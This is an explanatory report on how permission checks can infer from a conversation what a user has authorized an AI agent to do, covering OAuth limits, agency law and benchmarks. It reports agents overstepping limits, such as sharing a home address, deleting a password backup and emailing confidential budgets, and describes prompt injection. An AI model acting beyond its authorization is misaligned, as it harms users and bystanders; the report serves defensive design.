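# Inferring what a user has authorized an AI agent to do from a long conversation

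## Why would a conversation be used to decide what an agent may do?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools as well as write text. It can read a mailbox, send a message, pay a bill or delete a file. It does each of these by issuing a tool call, a request to run one action with specific details, such as which file to delete or how much to pay and to whom. The agent acts on behalf of a person or organization called its principal, usually the user. Often, a permission check between the agent and its tools allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. Traditionally, such checks rely on permissions that the user sets in advance, but these are too coarse for agents. A check can instead use the conversation to work out what the user wants and has allowed, and let through only the calls that fit.

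In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Meta's new agent Muse handle his listing for a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about it. He had clearly allowed something, since a seller who wants a pickup must at some point tell the buyer where to come, but it is harder to say whether that covered giving a stranger his address without checking with him. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorization it already had.

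### What a credential leaves out

Most web services use OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password, to control what an outside application may do. The user agrees on a consent screen, and the application receives a token. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes this token as carrying the user's consent, a scope and a duration. The scope names a kind of action, such as listing contacts or making a transfer, and whoever holds the token can perform that kind of action.

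The widest Gmail scope on Google's list lets an application read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a user's mail. If an agent holds that scope and the user asks for a summary of the week's messages, a call that deletes the inbox still comes with a valid token, falls within the scope and goes through. A read-only scope would make the deletion impossible, and Google tells developers to choose the narrowest scope that will do. That works for an application with one job, but a general assistant may summarize mail on Monday, answer it on Tuesday and clear out newsletters on Wednesday, so it holds the permissions for all three tasks every day. A scope sets the most an application can ever do, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, and any single request may need only a small part of that.

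Narrower permission scopes are of limited help. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, and the user has to agree to get the task done. That permission can't specify the amount or the payee. When the researchers simulated transfer calls with one or the other changed, every call passed the scope-based check, because the check examines neither. One could add a scope for transfers up to $500 and another for transfers to Bob, but the combinations multiply. Some values also aren't known when the user gives permission. If the task is to transfer a quarter of a bank balance, the agent still has to look up the balance. A proposed extension of OAuth lets a request include exact values, but every call then needs a separate approval.

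A spending cap is no substitute either. Sharma and colleagues observe that if the cap is $500 and the user says to pay $100, the agent still has no permission to pay $499.

The user's request would settle these cases, but the servers that issue permissions usually don't have it. *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (El Helou, Ryder and colleagues, 2026) mainly criticizes current authorization servers for applying fixed policies without access to the task the user gave the agent. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech whom Sataua interviewed, compared using an agent to handing someone your keys along with a to-do list. OAuth manages the access that the keys stand for, but the tasks on the list are in the conversation.

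### Why not ask the user every time?

An obvious remedy is to show the user each consequential tool call and wait for approval, as many agents do. Users usually approve. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Amazon's programming agent Kiro.

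Such rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably fine. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been laxer than real owners because they had no project of their own to lose, and the check is Anthropic's own product. A clearly dangerous command is also easier to catch than a harmless-looking one that the user never asked for. Still, the result fits older research on permissions, which *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) summarizes as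 showing that people grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

Users also switch permission prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and in the week that Giri and Raina sampled, 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with a setting that lets every tool run without approval.

According to Anthropic, however, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This number alone isn't enough to support a firm conclusion, but people do seem to judge what they want done much more carefully than the fortieth shell command they are asked to approve. That is a reason to look at what they wrote when they were paying attention.

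Companies have drawn a similar conclusion. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Sometimes an agent infers permission without telling the user. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the log also marked approval as not required.

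### From conversation to decision

A permission check that relies on the conversation has to get through a chain of four steps:

conversation → task record → comparison with a proposed tool call → allow, block or ask

A model, or sometimes a set of rules, uses the conversation to produce a task record, which is a statement of what the user wants and allows. The input is the user's messages and, in some designs, the agent's replies and the results of its tool calls. When the agent proposes a tool call, a check compares the call with the record, then lets it run, stops it, or sends the user a question.

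Zhu and Wang give the example of a user who asks to see this period's records with a summary of any anomalies. The task record permits reading and summarizing, limits both to the current period, and rules out exports and changes. If the agent then tries to export the whole database, the call fails, even though the agent's credentials would allow it. Some systems don't write down such a record. The check described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and asks for a verdict, so the record is only implicit in how the model interprets the text.

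The opening request is often not enough to determine what an agent may do. Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that users typically state a goal and leave the steps to the agent, which discovers many of them along the way. Users can also give permission later in the conversation. In another of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. A check that reads only this first message must allow any deletion or none, because the user doesn't pick a record and confirm the deletion until some turns later.

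Credentials still matter when the conversation is used to decide what an agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls natural-language prompts on their own an incomplete tool for setting permissions, and proposes translating them into structured rules that people can audit. Zhu and Wang let the task record narrow what the credentials allow but never expand it. A misreading therefore cannot give an agent new powers, but it can leave the agent with all the powers its credentials grant. For an agent with the widest Gmail scope, these include deleting every message.

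Another problem is circularity, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes as a structural weakness. If a model writes the policy that controls it, anyone who can manipulate the model can widen its permissions. Using a separate model to record what the user authorized removes this direct circularity, but that model can still make mistakes, which are hard to correct later. If the record omits something the user asked for or includes something the user never said, the decision can be wrong even when the agent's action is compared with the record correctly.

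### Wrongful permits and wrongful blocks

A wrongful permit is a tool call that the check allowed although the user had not authorized it, and a wrongful block is one that the check stopped although the user had authorized it. The literature has no settled names for these errors. El Helou and colleagues count a wrongful permit as a false positive, while Anthropic counts it as a false negative.

When an agent is wrongly permitted to act, the user can lose money, data or privacy, and other people are often harmed too. Robb's buyer went to a house where nobody was expecting a visitor. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Colleagues can lose work this way even though they had no part in the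 conversation.

Wrongly blocking an action mostly affects the user, who waits, repeats an instruction or finds a task half done. This usually does less harm than wrongly allowing one. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code's check blocks a harmless action, the agent typically tries again and finds another route. But a user who meets too many blocks can turn the check off, just as a user who meets too many permission prompts can.

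### What length adds

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The user's messages, the agent's replies and the results of tool calls all take up space in the window, and an agent that works for hours can fill it.

Systems commonly handle long conversations through compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary. A model that works from the summary has no access to anything the summary omits. Zhou and Zhang warn that a summary mixing facts with an approval can obscure what the user approved.

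In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, file or email that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Zhu and Wang imagine a user who wants a summary of an attachment that contains a command to ignore prior instructions and export all records.

### Maya's dinner

The following invented conversation includes most of these difficulties. Maya asks an agent to find a restaurant for twelve people on Thursday. At turn 6, she tells it to stay under $900 and to book nothing until she says so. At turn 15, she moves the dinner to Friday. At turn 22, the agent proposes a restaurant that requires a $200 deposit, and at turn 23 Maya writes "looks good". The agent must then decide whether it may pay the deposit.

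Her credentials don't help. If the agent can charge her card, the payment will go through, and $200 is well under $900. A good task record would develop like this:

| Point in the conversation | Date | Spending limit | May the agent book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request | Thursday | None stated | Not stated |
| Turn 6 | Thursday | Under $900 | Not until Maya says so |
| Turn 15 | Friday | Under $900 | Not until Maya says so |
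| Turn 23 | Friday | Under $900 | Depends on what "looks good" answered |

The instruction to book nothing is a standing restriction, meaning it stays in force until Maya withdraws it. By turn 22 it is sixteen turns old, and a summary of the conversation may have left it out. Without it, the deposit looks like a routine step in arranging a dinner. Even if the instruction is still in the record, the result of the check depends on whether paying a deposit counts as booking. It almost certainly does, because the restaurant takes the money to hold the table.

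In turn 15, Maya changes only the day. Replacing the whole record of the task with her latest message would also remove the spending limit and the restriction. Adding the message without removing Thursday would leave both days in the record, so a deposit for a Thursday table would seem to match it.

The meaning of Maya's "looks good" depends entirely on the message it answers. If the agent had written that the restaurant could seat twelve on Friday for about $840, and had asked whether to pay the $200 and book, her reply lifts the restriction and authorizes the payment. If the agent had instead described the menu, mentioned that large groups pay a deposit, and offered to look for alternatives, her reply says only that she likes the restaurant. A check that reads only the user's messages and the tool calls, as Anthropic's does, cannot distinguish the two cases because her words are the same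 in both. Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages so that the agent's arguments cannot cause the check to make a bad decision.

The agent has proposed a restaurant that requires a deposit, but nobody has asked Maya whether to pay it. The safer reading is that she has approved the choice of restaurant and that the agent should get a clear yes before spending anything. She may be out $200 if the agent pays and she meant only that the menu looked nice, though if she meant "go ahead", another party may take the table while the agent waits.

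## Is an action that serves the user's goal thereby authorized?

Paying the $200 deposit would help Maya get the Friday dinner for twelve she asked for, but that doesn't mean she has authorized the payment. There are usually several ways to reach a goal, and the person who set it may find some of them unacceptable. A check that actions match the user's intent has to define "intent", because the word has at least four meanings, and an action can match one without matching another.

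### Four meanings of "intent"

| Meaning | Maya's deposit |
|---|---|
| What the user said | "Book nothing until I say so", and later "looks good" |
| What the user meant | Perhaps only that she likes the restaurant |
| What the user would approve if asked | Perhaps the payment, if the restaurant would refund it |
| What the user has the right to grant | A payment from her own card, but perhaps not from her employer's |

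Even if "looks good" was only a compliment, Maya might have agreed to the deposit if the agent had asked, or she might have wanted to know about refunds first. And if she is using a company card and her employer requires a manager to approve deposits, even a plain "yes, pay it" from her isn't enough to authorize the payment.

Zhu and Wang similarly distinguish among the user's stated request, the system's interpretation of it, and the part of that interpretation that the organization's policies allow. They base intent on the content of the request rather than the user's unobservable state of mind, so their account of intent does not account for what the user would approve if asked.

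A user may refuse an action even if it looks helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who ruled on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. A second group, to whom an automatic review referred the same seven actions, approved them 46% of the time. A third group had set rules in advance for each kind of action, and approved 67% of the cases that their rules left for them to decide.

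The groups aren't perfectly comparable. Members of the third group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", and Yan added people to it after the random assignment had ended. Nobody had real money at stake either. But an agent that assumed approval instead of asking would often have been wrong. Of the people who ruled on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, 32% approved the lounge pass and 21% approved a public post about the trip.

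Yan also distinguishes authorization from preference. A ride to the airport was part of the task, but a participant might still want the agent to ask before paying for it. Maya's instruction at turn 6 is similar, because she wants the agent to arrange a booking but wants to make the final decision herself.

### What agency law counts as authority

Human agents also get incomplete instructions, and agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, covers such cases. The Restatement (Third) of Agency sets out the US rules. Under section 2.01, printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, in line with what the principal (the person the agent acts for) has conveyed, that the principal wants the agent to act. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* tells students to check whether the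 belief is reasonable and whether it rests on something the principal said or did.

Legally, authority in this sense depends on what a reasonable agent would believe the principal wants, given what the principal has conveyed. This can differ from what the principal privately wants. If Maya writes "yes, book it" while half hoping that someone will suggest another restaurant, the agent has authority to book. If she would be glad for the agent to go ahead but has given no sign of it, the agent has no authority, even if it guesses her wishes correctly.

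Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, even if neither of them mentioned it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes an agent who has to send something and may spend up to $100. If the mail has been unreliable, the agent can reasonably choose UPS at a price within the limit, but has no authority to spend more.

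A court applied the limit in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, a 2018 case described in Open Casebook. It held that a tax and estate planning attorney lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form. Tax and estate planning doesn't normally involve giving up a client's right to a trial.

Under Section 2.02, an agent should also give the principal's instructions the meaning it knows the principal intends. If it doesn't know, it should read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context.

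By this standard, a deposit that holds a table is plausibly incidental to booking one. If Maya had only told a human assistant to book somewhere for twelve at under $900, the assistant could probably have paid the deposit. But she also said to book nothing until she said so, and section 8.09 requires agents to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Implied authority covers what the principal's instructions leave open, and Maya's instructions didn't leave open whether to book.

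Section 3.04 comes closest to addressing what a user has the right to grant. Under it, an individual can act as principal only if she would have the legal capacity to act in person. The section isn't about company spending rules, but the same idea applies to them, so Maya can't pass on a permission she doesn't have.

Agency law applies to software only by analogy, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) insists. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment in the Restatement that a computer program cannot "at present" be an agent in the legal sense. Human agents who exceed their authority can also be liable for the consequences, a deterrent that doesn't apply to software. A court can hear from both sides after the event, but a permission check has to decide before each tool call, using only the conversation. The check can still apply the law's test of what a reasonable person reading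 the messages would take the user to want the agent to do.

### Literal and generous readings

Reasonable people will disagree about whether some actions are authorized, so the designer of a check has to choose how literally to read the user's instructions. On a literal reading, the agent may do only what the user's words name. Users and auditors can then predict what the check will allow, and the agent's own ideas never count as permission. Anthropic's check for Claude Code leans toward this reading. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if it would help with the task. Three of Anthropic's examples show how this works.

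In the first case, the agent took a request to "clean up old branches" to include those on the shared server. Anthropic's check would block the deletion because the request was vague and the loss irreversible. But "old branches", taken literally, does cover the ones on the server, so a literal reading isn't always the narrow one. Protecting the user here requires a further principle, that vague words shouldn't authorize permanent losses.

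In another case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched for it, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had clearly authorized a cancellation, but the agent had guessed which job to cancel. That job might have belonged to someone else, in which case the user had no right to cancel it. Blocking the call makes sense, but the policy has a drawback. Anthropic's check doesn't have access to the agent's search results, so it can't distinguish a job the agent looked up correctly from one it made up.

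The third example is the message "can we fix this?", which the check treats as a question, not an order. This is sensible if the user wants to know whether a fix is possible. But people often phrase requests as questions, and a user who writes "can you book it?" usually wants a booking. Under section 2.02, a human agent who knew this habit could act on it, but Anthropic's rules for interpreting users' messages are the same for everyone. A user who did mean the question as an order usually has to send one more message.

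*Governing AI Agents* points out that requests for clarification burden the principal and can undermine the value of delegating at all. An agent that needs separate permission for each step doesn't save its user much work. This is the main argument for a generous reading, on which the agent may take any step that a sensible person would see as part of the job.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that an agent can do harm by interpreting a request too broadly. They casually asked four programming agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two files were trash, two belonged to the project, and one was an old-looking backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would have deleted the trash and asked about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

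Qu and colleagues also ran 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code running on GLM-4.6 overstepped the user's consent in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% with the statement and 15.8% without it. The researchers had picked these scenarios by hand, and the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a broader set that varied several other features at once, so its size depends on the tasks. Still, agents seem to respect a boundary more reliably when it is stated than when they have to infer it, which is a good reason to keep an explicit task record.

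A check on an agent's actions can make the same mistake as the agent if it interprets the user's request too broadly. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its check had let through and found that in most cases the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the check accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history.

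A sensible compromise is to interpret the user's instructions broadly when a mistake would be easy to undo and literally when it wouldn't. Anthropic does something like this in Claude Code, which can read files and edit those inside the project without the check that applies to riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. However, reading a file can also be harmful, and it can't be undone once the agent has seen something private.

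### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

Reading too much is the most common kind of overreach that Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found. They define authorization drift as an agent going beyond its permissions while pursuing the user's goal, with no attacker involved. They write the boundary of a task as B = (D, T, S, H):

- D is the data that the agent may access.
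- T is the set of tools that it may use.
- S is the scope of the task, including whom and what it may affect.
- H is the time over which the agent may keep acting or storing information.

For each action a in a run, φ(a, B) is 1 if the action crosses the boundary and 0 if it doesn't. A run counts as drift if φ(a, B) is 1 for at least one action.

The Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 simulated tasks, from cloud administration to personal errands. Each is meant to include a permitted way to finish the job and some tempting actions that the job doesn't need. In one task, a user named Priya asks for a scheduling poll, a link to share with colleagues, and the winning time once four people have voted. The agent needs only three tool calls, which create the poll, check the results and close it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all this and then took three further actions, including sending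 calendar invitations in Priya's name. A field in the poll's results had recommended invitations, but Priya had not asked for them.

The harm can be more serious. In another task, a user wanted a summary of the third-quarter financial report for the marketing team. One model read the report and emailed the summary. Another also opened confidential board minutes and included the next quarter's budget plans in its email.

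Cao and colleagues tested 13 models and collected 25,207 runs. The models that completed more than 90% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3%, but it completed just 27% of the tasks. Across all 13 models, those that completed more tasks tended to drift more (correlation 0.86). An agent that does little has few chances to overstep, so a low drift rate alone doesn't show restraint. When the researchers split one Qwen model's work between a planner and an executor, drift fell from 61% to 8%, but task success in the runs without drift also fell, from 94% to 23%.

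Most of the tasks can be completed without drift. To check whether the tasks force capable models to drift, the researchers looked at up to 32 runs of each task, four from each of eight models. On 86% of tasks, at least one run succeeded without drift, but on the average task only 34% of runs did. On 35 tasks, about 5% of the total, agents succeeded only by drifting.

These rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers built the benchmark to tempt them. Their automatic filter passed a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted, although about half of the tasks went to human review instead. A model revised the tasks that failed, with instructions to strengthen hints that agents had ignored. It could also add a vague requirement when a request gave agents no reason to look for more context. Priya's request ends with a vague requirement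 that the follow-up feel "appropriate given the team's familiarity with each other". The benchmark counts looking up the voters' profiles as a violation, but a human assistant might reasonably take that requirement as a reason to look them up.

A deeper difficulty is that the boundary between permitted actions and violations rests partly on implicit professional norms, and a language model drafted the lists of violations. One person audited 20 of the tasks and found that only 14 had a workable permitted path, only 14 had valid success criteria, and 12 passed all five of the audit's tests. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the problems also weaken the 86% figure, which depends on the success criteria. On the other hand, the scoring may miss some violations, because it catches only those listed in advance.

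The benchmark is more convincing as a comparison between models on the same tasks. Designers of a permission check can't assume that a more capable agent will stay within bounds without help. Stating the boundary doesn't remove the problem either. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on security tasks that they could not complete without breaking the user's explicit limits. Depending on the model, agents broke the limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. The rates would probably be lower on tasks with a permitted solution.

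### What a complete task record must hold

If serving the goal isn't enough, a task record that holds only the goal isn't enough either. This is what the record for Maya's dinner should contain after turn 23, on the cautious reading of "looks good":

| Part of the record | Maya's dinner |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find and book a dinner for twelve on Friday |
| Objects | The restaurant that Maya liked, and the card she wants to use |
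| Limits | Under $900 |
| Standing restrictions | Book nothing until Maya says so |
| Conditions | A clear yes from Maya to this booking allows the agent to pay the deposit |
| Expiry | That permission covers one deposit and ends when the agent has booked the table |
| Who said each part | Maya set the date, the budget and the restriction; the restaurant set the deposit |

The objects have to be specific, or the agent will guess them, as it did with "cancel my job". If Maya hasn't said which card to use, the record should mark that detail as missing. Unlike a limit, a condition can make a forbidden action permitted, so it has to specify the event that permits the action. A compliment about the restaurant doesn't qualify here.

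Expiry matters because a permission can last longer than its purpose. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, a human agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. Under section 3.10, it also ends when the agent has notice that the principal has revoked it. A record of permissions needs to cover both changed circumstances and revocation, though recognizing a change of mind in conversation is a separate problem.

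Zhu and Wang's system stores much of this in an "intent certificate". The certificate lists the kinds of action that the request allows and rules out, along with limits on resources and effects, an expiry time and any revocation. It also identifies the message that gave the permission and the component that interpreted it. But each certificate is made for a particular request and meant to be short-lived, so in a long conversation the system has to carry standing restrictions forward.

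Anyone who interprets the record later needs to know the source of each part. An entry that reads only "deposit: $200" could mean that Maya agreed to pay $200 or that the restaurant asked for it.

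## How do systems turn a conversation into permissions?

A system has to write a record as detailed as the one for Maya's dinner and then act on it. A language model usually interprets the conversation, because ordinary code can't work out what "looks good" refers to. The main designs differ in what the model produces, when it does so, and how much of the final decision it makes.

| Design | What the model produces | When | What allows or blocks a call |
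|---|---|---|---|
| Extract and match | A short statement of the task | When the agent requests a tool | A second model |
| Generate a policy | Rules for each tool | Before the agent starts work | Ordinary code |
| Narrow only | Limits on existing permissions | At each new request | Ordinary code, which also applies the existing permissions |
| Prepare the options | A choice from a fixed list | At each request or tool call | Ordinary code |
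| Judge each call | A verdict | At each tool call | The verdict, which a gateway carries out |

### Extracting a task and matching tools to it

Many organizations attach permissions to a role, such as accountant. Task-based access control, an idea from the 1990s, attaches them to a task instead and withdraws them when the task ends. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, define the policy Π for a task t in this way (with the notation slightly simplified):

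Π = {(s, x) : s ∈ tools(t), x ∈ transactions(t, s)}

Here tools(t) is the set of tools task t needs, and transactions(t, s) is the set of operations the task needs with tool s, such as reading or writing. Suppose an agent has to count the day's new sales leads and post the number in a chat channel. The policy contains two pairs, (sales database, read) and (chat channel, post). If the agent tries to change the sales database, the call fails because the policy doesn't contain (sales database, write).

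Older systems look up the pairs in a list of known tasks, so they can't handle tasks that aren't on it. Fleming and colleagues have a model write the pairs instead. The organization gives each tool a risk score in advance. The model works out the risk of the whole task, for instance by taking the highest score among the task's tools, and estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. If either number is above a threshold, a security officer reviews the policy. The sales task has a risk of 3.0 out of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so it goes ahead. Isolating a hacked database has a risk of 9.5 and an uncertainty of 0.75, so an officer reviews its policy. These are worked examples, not experimental results, and a model that misunderstands a task may also misjudge its uncertainty.

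In this design the agent submits the description of the task, so a malicious agent can ask for more than its user wanted. El Helou and colleagues, who also work at Cisco, take the description from the conversation instead. Their system, Continuous Agent Semantic Authorization (CASA), works as follows:

1. A layer of software intercepts all traffic between the agent's application and the user, the model and the tools, and keeps a log of it.
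2. When the agent requests a tool, a model reads the user's messages, the agent's replies and any earlier tool results. It writes a short, self-contained statement of the task.
3. The authorization server, which issues permissions, receives this statement with the name and description of the requested tool.
4. A second model on the server decides whether the tool is appropriate for the task. If it is, the server can grant the scopes that the tool needs.

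Sending only the statement saves time and money, and it keeps private conversation off the authorization server. But the second model can't correct the first model's mistakes. It may wrongly block a tool if the statement leaves out part of the task, or wrongly permit one if the statement adds a goal the user never stated. It also judges each tool separately, so it can reject one that looks irrelevant but is a necessary first step.

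The second model doesn't receive the arguments of the call, such as the amount of a payment. CASA has five further checks in ordinary code, and one of them compares the arguments the application sends with those the agent's model chose. This check stops an application from secretly redirecting a transfer, but it can't stop a transfer if the agent's model chose the wrong account.

For Maya's conversation, a good statement after turn 23 might be "Find a restaurant for twelve on Friday for under $900. Maya likes the proposed restaurant but has not approved a booking or a deposit." A worse one would be "Book a restaurant for twelve on Friday for under $900." This describes Maya's goal fairly, which is the extractor's job, but it leaves out her instruction to book nothing yet. Given this statement and a tool for paying restaurant deposits, the second model would probably approve the tool.

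The extractor has the agent's replies, so it can in principle determine whether "looks good" answered a question about payment. If it gets this wrong, the server can't correct the mistake, because it has only the extractor's statement. Even a perfect statement doesn't protect the details of a call. Once Maya has clearly approved the Friday booking, the server will also allow a call that pays $2,000 instead of $200, or one that pays for a table on Thursday, because both use the same tool.

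Zhou and Zhang describe a similar loss. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the written policy correctly records the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail server can validate this credential correctly and still deliver a different message to Bob. A system therefore has to understand what the user allowed and carry every restriction through to the place where the action happens.

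El Helou and colleagues tested CASA on single requests and on multi-turn conversations, and it generally made more errors on the conversations.

### Writing rules before the agent acts

Rules can cover details that a comparison of tasks and tools leaves out. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for each request. The model reads the request, the tools' documentation, and context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses, file names and the date. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, what patterns the arguments must match, and why. A simple program then checks every proposed call against these patterns. Because the program doesn't interpret language, a malicious email cannot persuade it to allow a call that the policy forbids.

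In one example, a user named Alice asks an agent to forward unread emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The policy forbids deleting emails and creating folders. It allows the agent to send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". This keeps the emails inside the company, but the rule doesn't fully match Alice's request. Because code enforces the rule exactly as written, the agent could send these emails to any colleague, and it would be blocked from forwarding a relevant email with the subject "Critical flaw in login page".

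Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks, each a single request. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without restrictions, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. That fixed policy failed to stop the agent from following a planted instruction to forward urgent emails to an unknown address. Conseca and a fixed policy that forbade all changes both stopped it, but the agent completed no tasks when all changes were forbidden. The test is small and has only one planted instruction, so it mainly shows that the approach can work.

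Generated rules can also vary from one run to the next. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, had a model write policies for the same functions several times with its randomness setting at zero. The policies' average similarity was only about 0.76, where 1 means identical. Their structure was fairly stable (0.91), but their meaning varied much more (0.60). Two people who ask for the same thing could therefore get different permissions.

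Given all of Maya's messages up to turn 15, a system like Conseca should write something like this:

| Tool | Allowed? | Pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for restaurants | Yes | Twelve people, Friday | Maya wants a dinner for twelve on Friday |
| Book a table | No | None | Maya said to book nothing until she says so |
| Pay a deposit | No | None | A deposit holds a table, so it counts as booking |

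Conseca would get this far only if it rewrote the policy during the conversation. It writes a policy for a single request, and Tsai and Bagdasarian list when a policy should change as an open question. A policy based on the opening request would specify Thursday, have no spending limit and perhaps allow a booking. After turn 23, the model would also have to decide whether "looks good" changes the last two entries to "Yes". If the model wrongly decides that it does, the code will allow the payment.

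Patterns for individual calls can't control a total, either. With a limit of $900 on each payment, an agent could pay $200 five times. *Trident* (2026) describes a system whose rules can count calls, fix their order and compare each one with earlier ones. It has three layers of policy:

- An administrator writes the root policy by hand before anyone uses the system. It applies to every task, and neither the agent nor the user can change it.
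- A model writes the task ceiling, which sets the limits for one task. It reads the user's request, the root policy and the definitions of the tools.
- The task policy contains what the agent may do at the moment. The same model writes its initial version.

At the start, a program checks that the task policy allows only calls that the task ceiling allows, and that the task ceiling allows only calls that the root policy allows. It then checks each call as the agent proposes it. The model finishes writing its initial rules before the agent reads any outside material, and it never receives the agent's proposals or the results of tool calls, so an email the agent reads can't influence the rules.

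This is a problem when the user's request depends on what an email contains. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's invoice that a manager, Jane, has forwarded. The root policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to three approved vendors, and the ceiling allows one payment. Because the payee is not yet known, the model selects a template that leaves the account blank. When the agent looks up the caterer in the company's vendor records, the program fills in the account number from those records. If the email contains a different account number, the payment fails.

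When a call fits the root policy but not the rules for the task, the user can approve that exact call once or ask for an amendment, such as permission for further payments to a vendor. The model drafts the amendment from the user's words, the program checks it against the root policy, and the user confirms it.

This procedure doesn't suit Maya's conversation well. Trident's amendments add permissions, and the paper describes none that removes one. If the model had read her opening request as permission to book, her instruction at turn 6 would come too late to change the ceiling. Trident also approves calls that exceed the ceiling, without asking the user, if all their inputs come from sources that no attacker could have influenced. This is reasonable protection against prompt injection but not against authorization drift, because a genuine account number for the restaurant is not evidence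 that Maya wants to pay the restaurant.

The paper reports tests with four models on 45 tasks in which the agent had to read untrusted material. In all but two tasks, part of the plan depended on that material. With planted instructions present, the agents completed 54% to 74% of tasks, and users faced about one approval request per run. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. When the researchers assumed that the user approved everything, 3% to 5% of attacks succeeded. Each run had a single task, and the user never changed their mind during it. The paper also includes a computer-checked proof that every call the agent executes satisfies the root policy. The proof doesn't depend on any model behaving correctly, so it can't establish that the model understood the user.

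### Letting inference narrow permissions but never widen them

Trident's root policy sets a limit that no task can exceed. Zhu and Wang treat an application's existing permissions in the same way, and write the rule as:

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

P_session(u) is the set of permissions the system derives from the user's request u, P_static(a) is what application a may do in general, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than".

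A gateway in front of the tools applies this rule. It takes a message from the authenticated user and produces an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request allows and rules out. A model, a set of rules or both can interpret the message. The gateway then gives the agent only the tools that the request justifies. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway checks its arguments and expected effects against the certificate, and the call itself against the application's general permissions. It can refuse the call, ask for clarification, save a draft, do a trial run, ask for confirmation or execute the call. If the interpretation is uncertain or the action is risky, the gateway can't execute the call immediately.

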